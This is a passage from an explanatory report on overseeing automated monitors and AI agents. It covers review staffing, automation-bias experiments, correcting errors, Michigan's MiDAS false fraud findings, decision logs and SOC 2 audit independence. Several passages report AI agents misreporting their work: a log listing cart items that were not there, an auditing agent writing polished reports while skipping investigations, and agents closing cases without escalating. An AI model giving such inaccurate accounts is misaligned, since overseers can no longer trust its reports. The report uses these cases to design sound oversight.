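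At the pump manufacturer, such a log would show who widened the permitted mismatch from 2% to 15%, and when. For an AI agent, it should also contain the model version, the instructions, each query and its result, and every alert the agent closed. The third party could store a daily cryptographic fingerprint of the log without seeing confidential invoices. The fingerprint is a short code that would no longer match the log if anyone later altered an entry.

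A log can't show that a decision was right. Alles and colleagues compare it to a security camera, which deters some thieves but doesn't stop every theft. They warn that the log could become a "digital data dump" in which nobody can find the important entries, much as Metro Bank's rejected transactions got lost among thousands of internal records. They also expected incentives to be a bigger obstacle than technology, since auditors would need a reason to keep records that others might use against them. People are more likely to read a short list of changed thresholds, disabled rules and new model versions than the full log.

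A company can decide whether to add another checker by comparing what it would cost with what it would save. Suppose the large company adds a second monitor that also misses 10% of errors, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two monitors' misses. It would catch 45 more errors a year and save $90,000. If it had a 2% false-alarm rate and its false alarms were independent of the first monitor's, clerks would have to review about 19,600 more false alarms at a cost of $196,000, so it wouldn't be worth adding. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the extra reviews would cost about $10,000, and the monitor would be worth adding.

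Planted errors also reduce the number of checks needed, because one test can cover several steps. If a false invoice enters the ledger and a clerk stops the payment, the feed, the monitor, the alert and the clerk all worked for that invoice. The company needs to test them separately only when a planted error gets through. The last check can then be simple enough for someone outside the accounts department to do by hand. They compare the list of planted errors with the list of stopped payments and treat any missing result as a failure.

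## Organising human review of an agent's findings

A company can measure how often its agent is wrong by planting errors, but someone still has to check whether a particular finding, such as the one about the pump invoice, is right. Which mistakes that person can catch depends on when they check.

### What each point of review hides

A reviewer can approve an agent's plan before it starts, confirm an action before the agent takes it, watch the agent work, or inspect the finished finding.

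| Point of review | What the reviewer can catch | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Approving the plan | The agent intends to search only one warehouse | A later search that fails or uses the wrong dates |
| Confirming an action | The agent is about to pay for 100 pumps instead of 90 | Whether the evidence behind the payment is sound |
| Watching live | The agent accepts the supplier's email without looking for a shipment | Whatever happens while the reviewer looks away |
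| Inspecting the finding | The records cited don't support the conclusion | Records the agent never opened |

Zhu and Cai point out that someone who approves a plan can't catch a wrong value in a later query, while someone who sees every query may miss the one that matters among hundreds. If the agent has already done something irreversible, asking for approval only notifies the reviewer.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which twelve employees of a large technology company supervised a web-browsing agent. They could edit its plan, approve irreversible actions and take over the browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it,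 which no plan would have revealed. Three participants noticed, but none of them found the right answer. Only two noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived out of state. The agent had asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

In another task, the agent's log listed three items in a shopping cart that held only two, and the participant believed the log. Someone confirming a payment therefore needs to see the payment system's record as well as the agent's description of the payment.

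*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that developers who watch software agents live use improvised cues to spot trouble, but that they talked most about reviewing finished work. Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing outputs alone can't reliably catch an agent's errors, so people need to supervise costly or irreversible actions while the agent is working.

An invoice agent that only reads records and writes reports can do little harm before someone reads the report, so its reviewers can concentrate on finished findings. If it can also release payments, someone should confirm any payment that would be hard to recover. The company can approve the agent's plan once, when it writes the agent's procedure, instead of every night. Live monitoring makes most sense during a trial, when staff are still learning where the agent goes wrong.

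### What to inspect in a finding

*(Over)Reliance on Test Agents in AI-Assisted Software Testing* (Enoiu, 2026) lists twelve "overreliance modes", each a different thing that people may accept from an agent without checking. The paper presents the list as a working taxonomy for software testing and includes no case studies to show how common each mode is. The list can still serve as a checklist, and five of the modes apply directly to the invoice agent.

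| Mode | What to ask | In the pump case |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What exactly does the finding assert? | The invoice is $2,000 too high, which doesn't prove fraud |
| Reason | What else would have to be true? | A late delivery explains the gap only if a second shipment exists |
| Evidence | Who made this record, and does it bear on the claim? | The carrier's tracking data is better evidence than the supplier's email |
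| Delegation | What did another agent check, and what did it leave out? | A second agent searched two of the three warehouses |
| Escalation | Should the agent have asked for help? | It couldn't open one warehouse's records but closed the case anyway |

The other seven modes are accepting the agent's goal, its strategy, its expected results, its summary of what it ran, a coherent argument whose evidence doesn't support the conclusion, tests it has regenerated, and tests it has updated. An invoice agent's expected results might come from a price list, so a reviewer should check that the list is current.

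Escalation is probably the hardest to inspect, because when an agent fails to ask for help, there is no request to read. The company has to write down when the agent must ask, such as when it can't open a record, and then check the agent's log for times it should have asked but didn't.

People can check an agent's work extensively and still miss errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short programming tasks with an AI agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but had a hidden fault. Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 faults. In 65 cases they did more than the required check, for example by rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own code. But they produced evidence that could reveal the fault in only 35 cases, and in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant.

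One hidden fault was in code that added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Invoice reviewers can similarly start by naming an error that would matter, then open the record that would look different if the agent had made that error.

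The tasks were short and the researchers planted the faults. Participants fixed 75% of the faults in the billing task but only 8% in the hardest task. The overall rate is therefore a poor guide to how many errors an accounts department would catch.

### How many findings people can review

A company can estimate how many reviewers it needs from three numbers:

reviewers = findings a day × minutes per finding ÷ minutes each reviewer has a day

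The large company's first monitor raises 20,880 alerts a year, or about 84 per working day. Suppose an agent investigates every alert and writes a finding, and a careful review of each finding takes ten minutes. The reviews would take 840 minutes a day, so the company would need 2.8 reviewers if each had five hours a day for the work. Clerks without an agent also took ten minutes per alert, so reviewing every finding this carefully would save no time. The agent might still improve the decisions, but it saves labour only if reviews are shorter or people skip some of them.

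Three reviewers would have an hour to spare on an average day. If 120 findings arrived in one day at the end of the month, they would finish 90 and need the next five ordinary days to clear the other 30.

A single reviewer who spread five hours over all 84 findings would have under four minutes for each. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They probably spent some of the extra time repairing the fault, but four minutes is still very little for comparing several records.

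It is better to divide the five hours according to how much harm a wrong finding could do and how easily the company could undo it.

| Possible harm | Findings a day | Review | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large and hard to reverse | 6 | All, before any action, 20 minutes each | 120 |
| Large but easy to reverse | 10 | All, the same day, ten minutes each | 100 |
| Small but hard to reverse | 8 | One key record each, before any action, five minutes | 40 |
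| Small and easy to reverse | 60 | A random four, ten minutes each | 40 |

A change to a major supplier's bank details needs the fullest review, because the company may never recover money sent to the wrong account. A hold on a large invoice is easier to undo, since a clerk can release it. A $2,000 overpayment is hard to recover from a supplier the company won't use again, but a regular supplier can deduct it from the next invoice.

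A finding that accuses someone should get the fullest review, however small the sum, because a false accusation can do harm beyond the money involved. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how a faulty accounting system at the UK Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. The system didn't use AI, but people accepted its output despite substantial evidence that it was wrong.

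The four findings chosen at random each day add up to 1,000 a year, out of 15,000 small and reversible findings. If all 1,000 are correct, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 0.3% on the error rate, or about 45 wrong findings a year.

The company should use fixed rules to sort findings by the amount in the ledger and the type of action. An agent that misjudges an invoice may also misjudge its importance, so the company shouldn't use the agent's own rating to choose who reviews the finding. The company can also make some actions easier to reverse. If approved payments don't leave the bank until the afternoon, for example, a reviewer has several hours to cancel them.

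### Which remedies have evidence

Some of the best experiments on remedies used a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. An automated aid, which was not an AI agent, diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. Engineering students could check each diagnosis by opening readings such as tank levels and gas flows, but they also had two other tasks.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested whether people check an automated diagnostic aid more after seeing it fail. They warned all 88 students that the aid could be wrong, and half then saw it give a wrong diagnosis early in the session. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 4.5% of the students who had seen the early failure followed it, compared with 20.4% of the others. In the longer sessions, students who had seen the early failure kept checking more for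 two hours, even as their trust in the aid recovered. Only 11 students in total followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

The kind of failure that reviewers see in training also matters. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports a study of 24 students. For half of them, the aid twice failed to raise an alarm during training. When the aid later missed another fault, 18% of these students missed it too, compared with 80% of the others. But the training had no effect on how carefully students checked the aid's diagnoses, and 74% of all participants followed a wrong one. The paper also describes an earlier experiment, in which students who saw wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't check more when there was no alarm. Training for invoice reviewers should therefore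 include problems that the agent failed to flag as well as findings that it got wrong.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. This fits the experiments, in which training reduced some errors but didn't eliminate them.

Giving the aid less to do did not solve the problem either. In another experiment, Manzey and colleagues divided 56 students into four groups. One group worked manually. For the other three, the aid gave only a diagnosis, gave a diagnosis and a list of actions, or carried out the whole repair once the student approved. When the diagnosis was wrong, 43%, 50% and 36% of the students in these groups, respectively, followed it. The differences between the three groups were not significant, though the groups were too small to rule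 out a moderate one. In the manual group, 13 of 14 students identified the same fault correctly. Limiting an agent to recommendations reduces the damage it can do by itself, but it may not make reviewers any better at spotting its mistakes.

Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened all the readings needed to recognise the error. The students who caught the error spent longer on each reading. A log showing that a reviewer opened the delivery record therefore doesn't prove that the reviewer took it in.

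The same experiment gives some support for practising without the tool. After two hours with an aid, students went back to working by hand. Those whose aid had carried out the repairs were no better at controlling the system than at the start, while the other aided students had improved. None of the groups got worse at diagnosing faults. Practice should therefore cover the steps that the agent normally carries out. A clerk who investigates five alerts a week without the agent would spend about 50 minutes a week on this practice. Two hours in a laboratory can't show how much skill it would preserve over several years.

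Evidence for rotating reviewers is only indirect. The testers in Anthropic's experiment blocked fewer dangerous commands late in a session, which is a reason to try shorter turns, but the results don't show that a break would restore their attention. The alertness that follows an obvious failure may also fade quickly. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. However, the one-in-11 result comes from only six people, and the effect lasted much longer in the spacecraft experiment. Planting a wrong finding every week or so would be an easy precaution.

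Reviewers can also judge a case before they see the agent's answer. Dissanayake and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which found that designs that make people think for themselves can reduce overreliance on AI. However, the reviewer then has to repeat much of the investigation. Reviewers at the large company would have time to do this for the four sampled findings a day, but not for all 84.

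Displays designed to help reviewers have had mixed results. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave twelve new participants a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with this display, compared with 271 with the ordinary one. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% without it, which the researchers did not consider a meaningful improvement. Participants who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

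The researchers suspect that green ticks contributed to this false confidence. The display ticked off a requirement whenever the agent's log showed it as met, even if the log was wrong. In an earlier round, participants had often accepted wrong answers because the agent's steps looked reasonable. A finding should still list the agent's assumptions and what it couldn't find, but only a reviewer or a separate check should be able to mark a requirement as met.

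### What authority a reviewer needs

Zhu and Cai argue that a reviewer must be able to inspect the evidence, reject or change a plan, pause the agent, revoke its access and restore a safe state. To inspect the evidence for the pump invoice, the reviewer must be able to open the ledger, delivery log and payment system directly. A reviewer who sees only the extracts that the agent selected can't find a record that the agent overlooked. Reviewers also need more choices than "accept" or "reject", such as paying for 90 pumps and holding the rest. If nobody has answered by the time a risky payment is due, the system should hold it and alert a manager.

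Reviewers are unlikely to use their power to stop a payment if doing so hurts their careers. A reviewer who takes 10.8 minutes per finding closes about half as many as one who takes 5.8, so a manager who ranks staff by findings closed may reward the one who misses more problems. The company should treat late fees from a reasonable review as a cost of the control and keep them off the reviewer's record. Honest suppliers still need to be paid, so a named manager should decide any case still open when payment is due.

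Reviewers also need to know the work. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of hidden faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although one group had only six people and the other seven. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. An experienced purchasing clerk may therefore be a better reviewer than someone who is only good at using agents.

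Kahn and colleagues recommend setting standards for what users must understand about a system, and revising policies as the technology changes. They describe how Tesla updated its driver-assistance software and sent drivers written notes that they could ignore. A company that gives its agent a new model or powers should show reviewers how the new version fails, and have them pass a short test before they approve its findings.

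### What to measure

Zhu and Cai suggest measuring detection, the quality of interventions, time, mental workload and how well people recover from failures. The company can measure detection by planting wrong findings, but it also has to count how many correct findings the reviewers reject.

Suppose two reviewers each get 100 test findings, 20 of them wrong. Ana rejects 18 of the wrong findings and 24 correct ones. Ben rejects 15 wrong findings and two correct ones. If accepting a wrong finding costs the company $2,000, Ana saves it $6,000 more than Ben, but she also rejects 22 more correct findings. She is the better reviewer only if rejecting a correct finding costs less than about $273.

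*ReplayRCA* (2026) similarly penalises AI supervisors in a simulated back office for both needless interventions and missed mistakes. Before each irreversible action, the supervisor either lets the agent proceed or replaces the action with another. A company can score human reviewers in the same way, but should also check whether their corrections were right, because Dissanayake and colleagues' participants sometimes recognised a fault but failed to fix it.

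Reviewers' confidence is a poor substitute for these measurements. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants failed to fix the hidden fault in 43 cases, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Eye movements and heart rate didn't reliably distinguish good reviews from bad ones either. Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful, but only for comparing reviews by the same person.

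The company should record how many minutes each review takes and how long suppliers wait. Questionnaires can measure reviewers' workload, and comparing detection rates at different hours and on busy and quiet days can show whether workload is affecting the reviews. If reviewers catch 90% of planted wrong findings in their first two hours but only half after that, the company should plan on two hours of careful review from each person a day, not five. Reviewing all 84 findings carefully would then take seven people a day instead of three.

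## Correcting errors and repairing what followed from them

A reviewer who rejects a wrong finding corrects only that case. If a fault in the monitor caused the error, the same fault has probably affected other records, and people may already have paid invoices, accused suppliers or signed reports because of it.

### The steps of a correction

Suppose a clerk at the pump manufacturer notices that the company paid for 100 pumps although the delivery record shows 90, and that the nightly match raised no alert. Someone had widened the permitted mismatch from 2% to 15%. A full response has nine steps:

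1. The clerk reports a possible fault in the monitor, not just one overpayment, to the employee responsible for it.
2. That employee contains the damage by holding payments that only the faulty match has cleared.
3. Clerks switch to a fallback and compare invoices with delivery records by hand, starting with the largest.
4. The employee works out the window of exposure, meaning the period in which the fault could have affected payments.
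5. The company re-examines every payment from that period using the 2% limit.
6. It corrects the decisions it has already made, by asking suppliers for refunds and reopening disputes it closed.
7. It tells everyone who relied on the match, including the finance director who told the board that payment controls were working.
8. The IT staff find out who changed the limit, why, and why nobody noticed.
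9. The company tests the repaired match on planted errors and on clean invoices before anyone relies on its silence again.

Some of these steps can overlap. The company should hold payments before it knows the cause. Metro Bank's look-back ended almost six years after its monitor went live, so the company should also warn the finance director before it finishes re-examining the payments. The IT staff should copy the settings and logs before repairing anything, because a repair can overwrite the evidence of when the fault began.

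### Stopping the process or letting it run

Engineers say a process "fails closed" if it stops when its monitor fails, and "fails open" if it carries on. The choice depends on whether a delay would do more harm than running without the monitor.

Changes to suppliers' bank details should fail closed, meaning that the company stops paying into new accounts if the monitor that checks them is down. A day's delay does little harm, but money sent to a criminal's account may be gone within hours.

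An electricity grid has to fail open, meaning that it must keep supplying power when its monitoring fails. When FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled in 2003, the company couldn't cut off the power, because the alarms were there to help prevent blackouts. The fallback was for operators to read the incoming data themselves and check it with neighbouring utilities, but they first had to know that the alarms had stopped.

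Ordinary payments fall in between. At the large company, 0.1% of payments are wrong and the monitor catches 90% of them. If the company loses the full amount of each wrong payment, releasing a payment while the monitor is down adds an expected loss of 0.09% of its value. If delaying a payment by a day costs $10 in late fees and phone calls, and the monitor will be back tomorrow, the company should hold payments above about $11,000 and release the rest. If it could later recover half the money from wrong payments, the limit would rise to about $22,000.

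### How long the fault lasted

Suppose an update on day 0 leaves the large company's monitor unable to read delivery records. The company makes 4,000 payments per working day, four of them wrong. Two of the four are for short deliveries, and the monitor used to catch 90% of these. The fault therefore lets through an extra 1.8 wrong payments a day at $2,000 each. The other rules still raise alerts, so nobody notices the fault until day 90. The company then reruns the repaired delivery check, which flags 1% of correct payments.

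| | Found after 90 working days | Found after five |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to re-examine | 360,000 | 20,000 |
| Extra wrong payments | 162 | 9 |
| Money to recover | $324,000 | $18,000 |
| Alerts to review | about 3,760 | about 209 |
| Cost of review at $10 each | $37,600 | $2,090 |

If the company plants a few short deliveries every week, it should find the fault within five working days, and every figure in the table shrinks by a factor of 18. Most of the review cost isn't extra, because clerks would have reviewed most of those alerts anyway if the monitor had been working. But after 90 days the work arrives all at once and would take one clerk 78 working days, and some suppliers will already have spent the money or closed.

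If every test catches the fault, the longest delay is five days, and a fault that is equally likely to start at any time in the week would last 2.5 working days on average. If each test has an 80% chance of catching it, the average rises to 3.75 days.

Weekly tests also show where the look-back should start. If nobody recorded the date of the update, the company has to go back to the last test the monitor passed. If there was no such test, it may have to go back to the day the monitor was installed. The look-back period ends only when a test shows that the repair works, which may be well after someone installs it.

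Some effects of the errors last beyond the 90 days. An AI agent might treat a supplier's clean record from that period as evidence that the supplier's next invoice is honest. The company should therefore correct the supplier's history as well as the payments, and recheck later decisions that used that history.

### Michigan's false fraud findings

Errors are harder to correct when a monitor has wrongly accused people. In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which checked for fraud by people claiming unemployment benefits. Until August 2015, MiDAS decided many of these cases without human involvement.

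MiDAS was conventional software, "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*. It followed "logic trees", branching sets of fixed rules that the agency had written. When an employer's wage records disagreed with a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. People had 10 days to answer online or 14 on paper. The software had no way of determining intent, but failing to answer counted as intentional fraud, and so did certain multiple-choice answers, even from people who said they had made an honest mistake.

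MiDAS then billed claimants for the benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. One claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, received a bill for $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty after she failed to answer a questionnaire. If nobody appealed within 30 days, the system began collecting the money, first by intercepting tax refunds. If that wasn't enough, the agency took part of the person's wages.

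Many false findings came from averaging wages over a whole quarter. Suppose someone earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses their job, and truthfully reports no wages for the other eight weeks. Their average is $500 a week, so they seem to have worked throughout the claim. Gilman (2026) adds in *Code and Consequences* that MiDAS searched for discrepancies up to six years back. Its questionnaires therefore often went to online accounts that people no longer had reason to open.

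The agency later reviewed every fraud finding from the period that nobody had appealed. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
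| All | 62,784 | 70% |

The better-known error rate of 93% comes from the agency's first review, which covered 22,427 cases (FOX 17, 2016). The state's Auditor General measured how often judges upheld the fraud findings that came before them. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that they upheld only 8%. The other 92% included cases that the judges modified or sent back to the agency, so they didn't clear everyone in that group. A federal appeals court later mistakenly attributed the 93% figure to the Auditor General.

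A reversal didn't always mean that the person owed nothing. The agency said that in most reversed cases people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of the reversals in one batch of cases involving staff to wage averaging. The agency reversed these unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and many employers didn't, so some of those claimants may have been working after all. The 85% therefore measures how often the agency couldn't support a finding of fraud, not how often the claimant was innocent. Even so, the agency should be able to prove fraud before it charges a fourfold penalty for it.

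The 44% reversal rate is a reason for caution about using staff as a fallback. A person's involvement didn't remove the fault, because staff could decide cases using the same logic trees as the software. Cases that went to investigators may have differed from the rest, so the gap between 85% and 44% doesn't measure how much the investigators helped. A consulting firm had advised the agency to have MiDAS recommend decisions for an examiner to review. That might have prevented many false findings, but only if examiners had been free to consider more than the logic trees covered.

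### How Michigan repaired the damage

The agency's director switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after staff warned her that the system was finding fraud too often, but collections based on earlier findings continued. The system collected $5,983.71 from Kristen Mendyk between May 2014 and July 2016, ending 11 months after the switch-off. She said she had misreported her wages by mistake, but later signed a court settlement admitting fraud. The state eventually settled a lawsuit by agreeing to suspend collections based on the automated findings and review the cases.

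The review also started slowly. In 2016 the governor's office said that state law prevented reviews of cases more than a year old. A congressman replied that, in the US Department of Labor's view, the law did not prevent these reviews where the state had not followed federal rules, according to Michigan Public (2016). The agency finished its review in August 2017, two years after the switch-off, and said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. Associated Press (2017) reported that the state had dropped criminal charges against 186 people the month before.

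Corrections can fail to reach people for the same reason the accusations did. The agency mailed Mendyk a new decision in October 2016, but it came back undeliverable, as several earlier letters had. In February 2019 the state was still looking for about 500 people who hadn't claimed their refunds, according to the State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019). An agency in this position needs to find a current address from another source, such as recent tax or employment records, before it sends anything.

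Compensation took longer than refunds and reached fewer people. A group of claimants sued in September 2015. A 2019 court ruling limited the case to people who first lost money on or after 9 March 2015, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action* (2022). Claimants whose losses began earlier were too late, even if they hadn't known about the accusation. The state agreed in 2022 to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024, according to the Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Bridge Michigan reports that more than 3,000 people were due a share, an average of less than $6,700 each. The agency's review had covered fraud allegations against 49,910 people. Gilman describes a separate $55 million settlement, still awaiting approval in April 2025, for people who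 had to repay benefits before their appeals were resolved.

The agency kept using MiDAS for other work, and a later state audit found that it had charged too small a penalty in about half of cases over 20 months, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential. Auditors said the agency had not programmed the fraud software correctly. A company that has fixed many false accusations should therefore also check that its system isn't too lenient. CBS News' *What Michigan residents can expect from state's new unemployment benefit system* describes the system Michigan has since launched.

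### Why errors persist after people report them

The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) recounts that the agency billed Grant Bauserman, the named plaintiff in the claimants' lawsuit, $19,910 in December 2014. He protested in time, as the agency's notice told him to do. The agency forwarded his protest to the state's hearing office, which sent it back. In June 2015 the agency took his tax refund despite his protest. It declared its findings "null and void" that September, three weeks after he sued, and returned the money.

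Errors persist partly because officials trust the system's record more than the person complaining. Gilman quotes an investigation of welfare algorithms in India, one of which had listed several thousand living people as dead. Officials often sided with the algorithms even when people proved that they were entitled to benefits. Sub-postmasters accused on the basis of records from the UK Post Office's accounting system had a similar experience.

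This can happen even if officials reason carefully. Suppose an official believes that 95% of fraud findings are right, that half of wrongly accused people complain, and that a quarter of guilty people do too. Then about 90% of complaints would come from guilty people, so rejecting any one of them seems reasonable. But if only 15% of findings are right, only about 8% of complaints come from guilty people. The official can't learn from a single complaint how many findings are right, and each rejected complaint looks like another case the system got right.

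Appeals decided by someone outside the agency can correct that belief if the agency counts the results. In Michigan, the backlog of appeals passed 26,000 in April 2015, and judges rarely upheld the fraud findings they reviewed. Agency managers instead complained repeatedly to the hearing office about judges who criticised MiDAS, according to a newspaper report that Gilman cites.

Counting appeals misses most of the errors. Only 4,955 fraud cases from the period ended in an appeal, while the agency later reversed about 44,000 that nobody had appealed, nearly nine for each appeal. People can't appeal a notice they never saw, and some who did see one may have doubted that they could win. Appeals are more useful as a sign that other findings may be wrong. If judges overturn most of the findings they review, the agency should pause collections and re-examine a random sample of those that nobody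 appealed.

Complaints also accomplish nothing when the people who receive them can't fix the problem. A later opinion in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* says that one team at the Michigan agency decided whether people had committed fraud, and another collected the money. When people called the collections unit to dispute a decision, staff told them to hang up and call customer service, because the agency didn't transfer calls between its toll-free numbers. According to Gilman, the agency failed to answer more than 90% of calls to its help line. The head of the collections unit had no power to stop a collection. The unit that handled bankruptcies had no procedure for checking whether a fraud finding was valid before it sent the file to the state's lawyers.

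Warnings from inside the agency also had little effect. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran its policy unit, testified that his recommendations against the fraud logic trees "went unheeded", though the court couldn't establish which director had received them. The director who took over in April 2014 said she had been unaware of any "issues" with the system.

A company can avoid much of this by giving every complaint a named owner who can pause the disputed action while someone checks it. The owner should also be able to order a search for similar cases. If three suppliers dispute the same kind of deduction in a week, the owner should look for a fault in the monitor before answering them one by one.

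### What an AI agent has to log

Even an owner with enough authority needs to know how the decision was made. MiDAS kept a simple log of each stage of a case, with the word "batch" beside any change the software had made automatically. In Mendyk's case, the agency's witness said an examiner had made the fraud findings, but the log showed "batch" beside the decisions, which had taken seconds and happened between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. Without that entry, the court would have had only the witness's account.

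An investigator can usually reproduce a fixed rule's mistakes by rerunning it, but an AI agent may not repeat its own. By then the model may also have been updated, or the warehouse may have corrected the delivery record. To reconstruct a decision, the company needs to have saved these things when the agent made it:

- the inputs, including a copy of every record and document as the agent received it
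- the exact model version, its settings, and the version of the written instructions, or prompt
- each tool call and its full result, including errors, empty results and the permissions in force
- each action the agent took, such as closing an alert or holding a payment, with the time and the name of anyone who approved it

Suppose the invoice agent closed the pump case as a late delivery. The log might show that the agent's search for a second delivery returned an error, and that the agent then relied on the supplier's email. The company can search the log for every other case the agent closed after a failed delivery search. It might need to re-examine 40 cases instead of the thousands the agent handled in the same period.

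The agent's own explanation can't replace this log. If someone asks a language model weeks later why it closed a case, it has no stored memory of the decision, so it writes a plausible explanation from whatever text it receives with the question. An explanation written at the time is more useful, but it can still leave out a failed search or describe a check that the agent never made. In the tests of auditing agents described earlier, one model returned well-formatted reports even though, according to its tool log, it had skipped investigations.

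MiDAS's notices had a similar weakness. They told recipients that they had misled the agency or concealed information, but gave no reason for believing that this was intentional, and the software had never examined intent.

An investigator can test an agent's stated reason by changing the evidence. If the agent wrote that it closed the pump case because of the supplier's email, the investigator can give the same model the saved inputs without the email and run it 20 times. If it still closes the case in 18 of those runs, the email probably wasn't decisive. This test works only while the old model is available, so the log must contain enough detail for a person to follow the case without running the agent again.

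The company should also keep each record in the log for at least as long as anyone can challenge the decision. Michigan's courts were still dealing with MiDAS findings from 2014 almost a decade later. The company should restrict access to the bank details and personal data in the log and prevent the agent from editing it. Comparing the log with a copy held by a third party would show whether anyone else had edited it.

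## Relying on someone else's assurance, and who answers for it

The pump manufacturer can test and repair its own monitor, but it has to take other companies' controls largely on trust. Suppose it rents its invoice-matching software from a vendor that also stores its suppliers' bank details. The manufacturer can't inspect the vendor's servers or watch its staff, so it asks for a security report signed by an independent auditor.

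### How a SOC 2 report is made

In the US, this assurance is usually a System and Organization Controls (SOC) 2 report, in which a certified public accountant (CPA) gives an opinion on the controls a vendor uses to protect its customers' data. The vendor runs the controls, such as closing the accounts of staff who leave. A compliance platform collects evidence that the controls work, such as a daily list of open accounts. The auditor tests the controls and reaches a conclusion, which the customer relies on.

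The vendor describes its own system, lists its controls and signs a statement that the description is accurate. The auditor has to choose the tests, carry them out, and write the results and the opinion. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type II report also covers whether the controls worked over some months.

Platforms can make this work much faster. Auditors can connect a platform to a client's systems and collect evidence automatically, where clients used to submit dozens of screenshots, according to *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (Journal of Accountancy, February 2026). But most platform companies aren't CPA firms, so they can't give the opinion themselves. A platform is also a monitor, with the same weaknesses as any other. An auditor who accepts a dashboard full of green ticks without testing it is assuming that the platform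 would have reported any problem.

A clean report is evidence of good controls only if vendors with poor controls are less likely to get one. Suppose 20 of 100 vendors have a serious weakness. A careful auditor gives clean reports to 76 of the 80 sound vendors and 6 of the 20 weak ones, so about 7% of the vendors with clean reports are weak. If an auditor passes everyone, that figure is 20%, the same as before the audit. A customer who sees only one report may not be able to tell which kind of auditor wrote it.

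### What fails when one party fills two roles

If the vendor chooses the auditor's tests, it can choose ones it will pass. If the platform writes the auditor's conclusions, they come from a company that sold its client a quick route to a clean report, and the auditor's signature adds no evidence. An auditor who runs the client's controls has the independence problem described at the start of this report.

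Financial and contractual ties can also merge roles, even when the parties keep separate titles. Suppose an audit firm signs 200 reports a year for one platform's clients at $5,000 each. If the firm reports a serious failure at one client and the platform stops sending it work, the firm loses $1 million a year in fees because of a single $5,000 report.

The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (April 2026) describes several such arrangements. An auditor may depend on one platform for referrals, or accept a deadline that the platform sets without regard to the evidence the audit needs. The platform may sell the audit as part of a package and control the fee. Some contracts make the auditor pay the platform for access to evidence, or forbid the two companies to "disparage" each other, which could stop the auditor from telling the client about a fault in the platform. If safeguards can't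 reduce such a threat to an acceptable level, the auditor should turn down the work.

The February article had already warned about the results. Some platforms had built networks of accounting firms, often small ones, and their marketing alluded to thousands of SOC 2 reports a year. Terry O'Brien, a director at the compliance auditor Schellman, said of some reports that "you can compare any five" and find them identical except for the client's logo. Schellman competes with cheaper auditors, so O'Brien has a reason to criticise them, but anyone who has several of the reports can check the claim by comparing them.

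### The allegations against Delve

Delve, an American start-up founded in 2023, sold a compliance platform that it marketed as using AI agents to collect evidence and write reports. In late December 2025 an anonymous sender emailed hundreds of its clients, saying that a publicly accessible spreadsheet had exposed their audit reports and that the reports were fraudulent. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, told clients that the claims were false and that human error had left the document public. He also assured them that they were in compliance.

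In March 2026 DeepDelver, an anonymous author who claimed to work for one of those clients, alleged in *Delve* (2026) that the platform supplied finished evidence for work nobody had done, including minutes of board meetings that never took place and a risk assessment with the same ten risks for every client. When the author's employer forgot to enrol some staff before the audit period began, Delve allegedly marked their training, background checks and laptop security as complete. The employer could also allegedly publish a web page listing its security measures before it had done any of the work.

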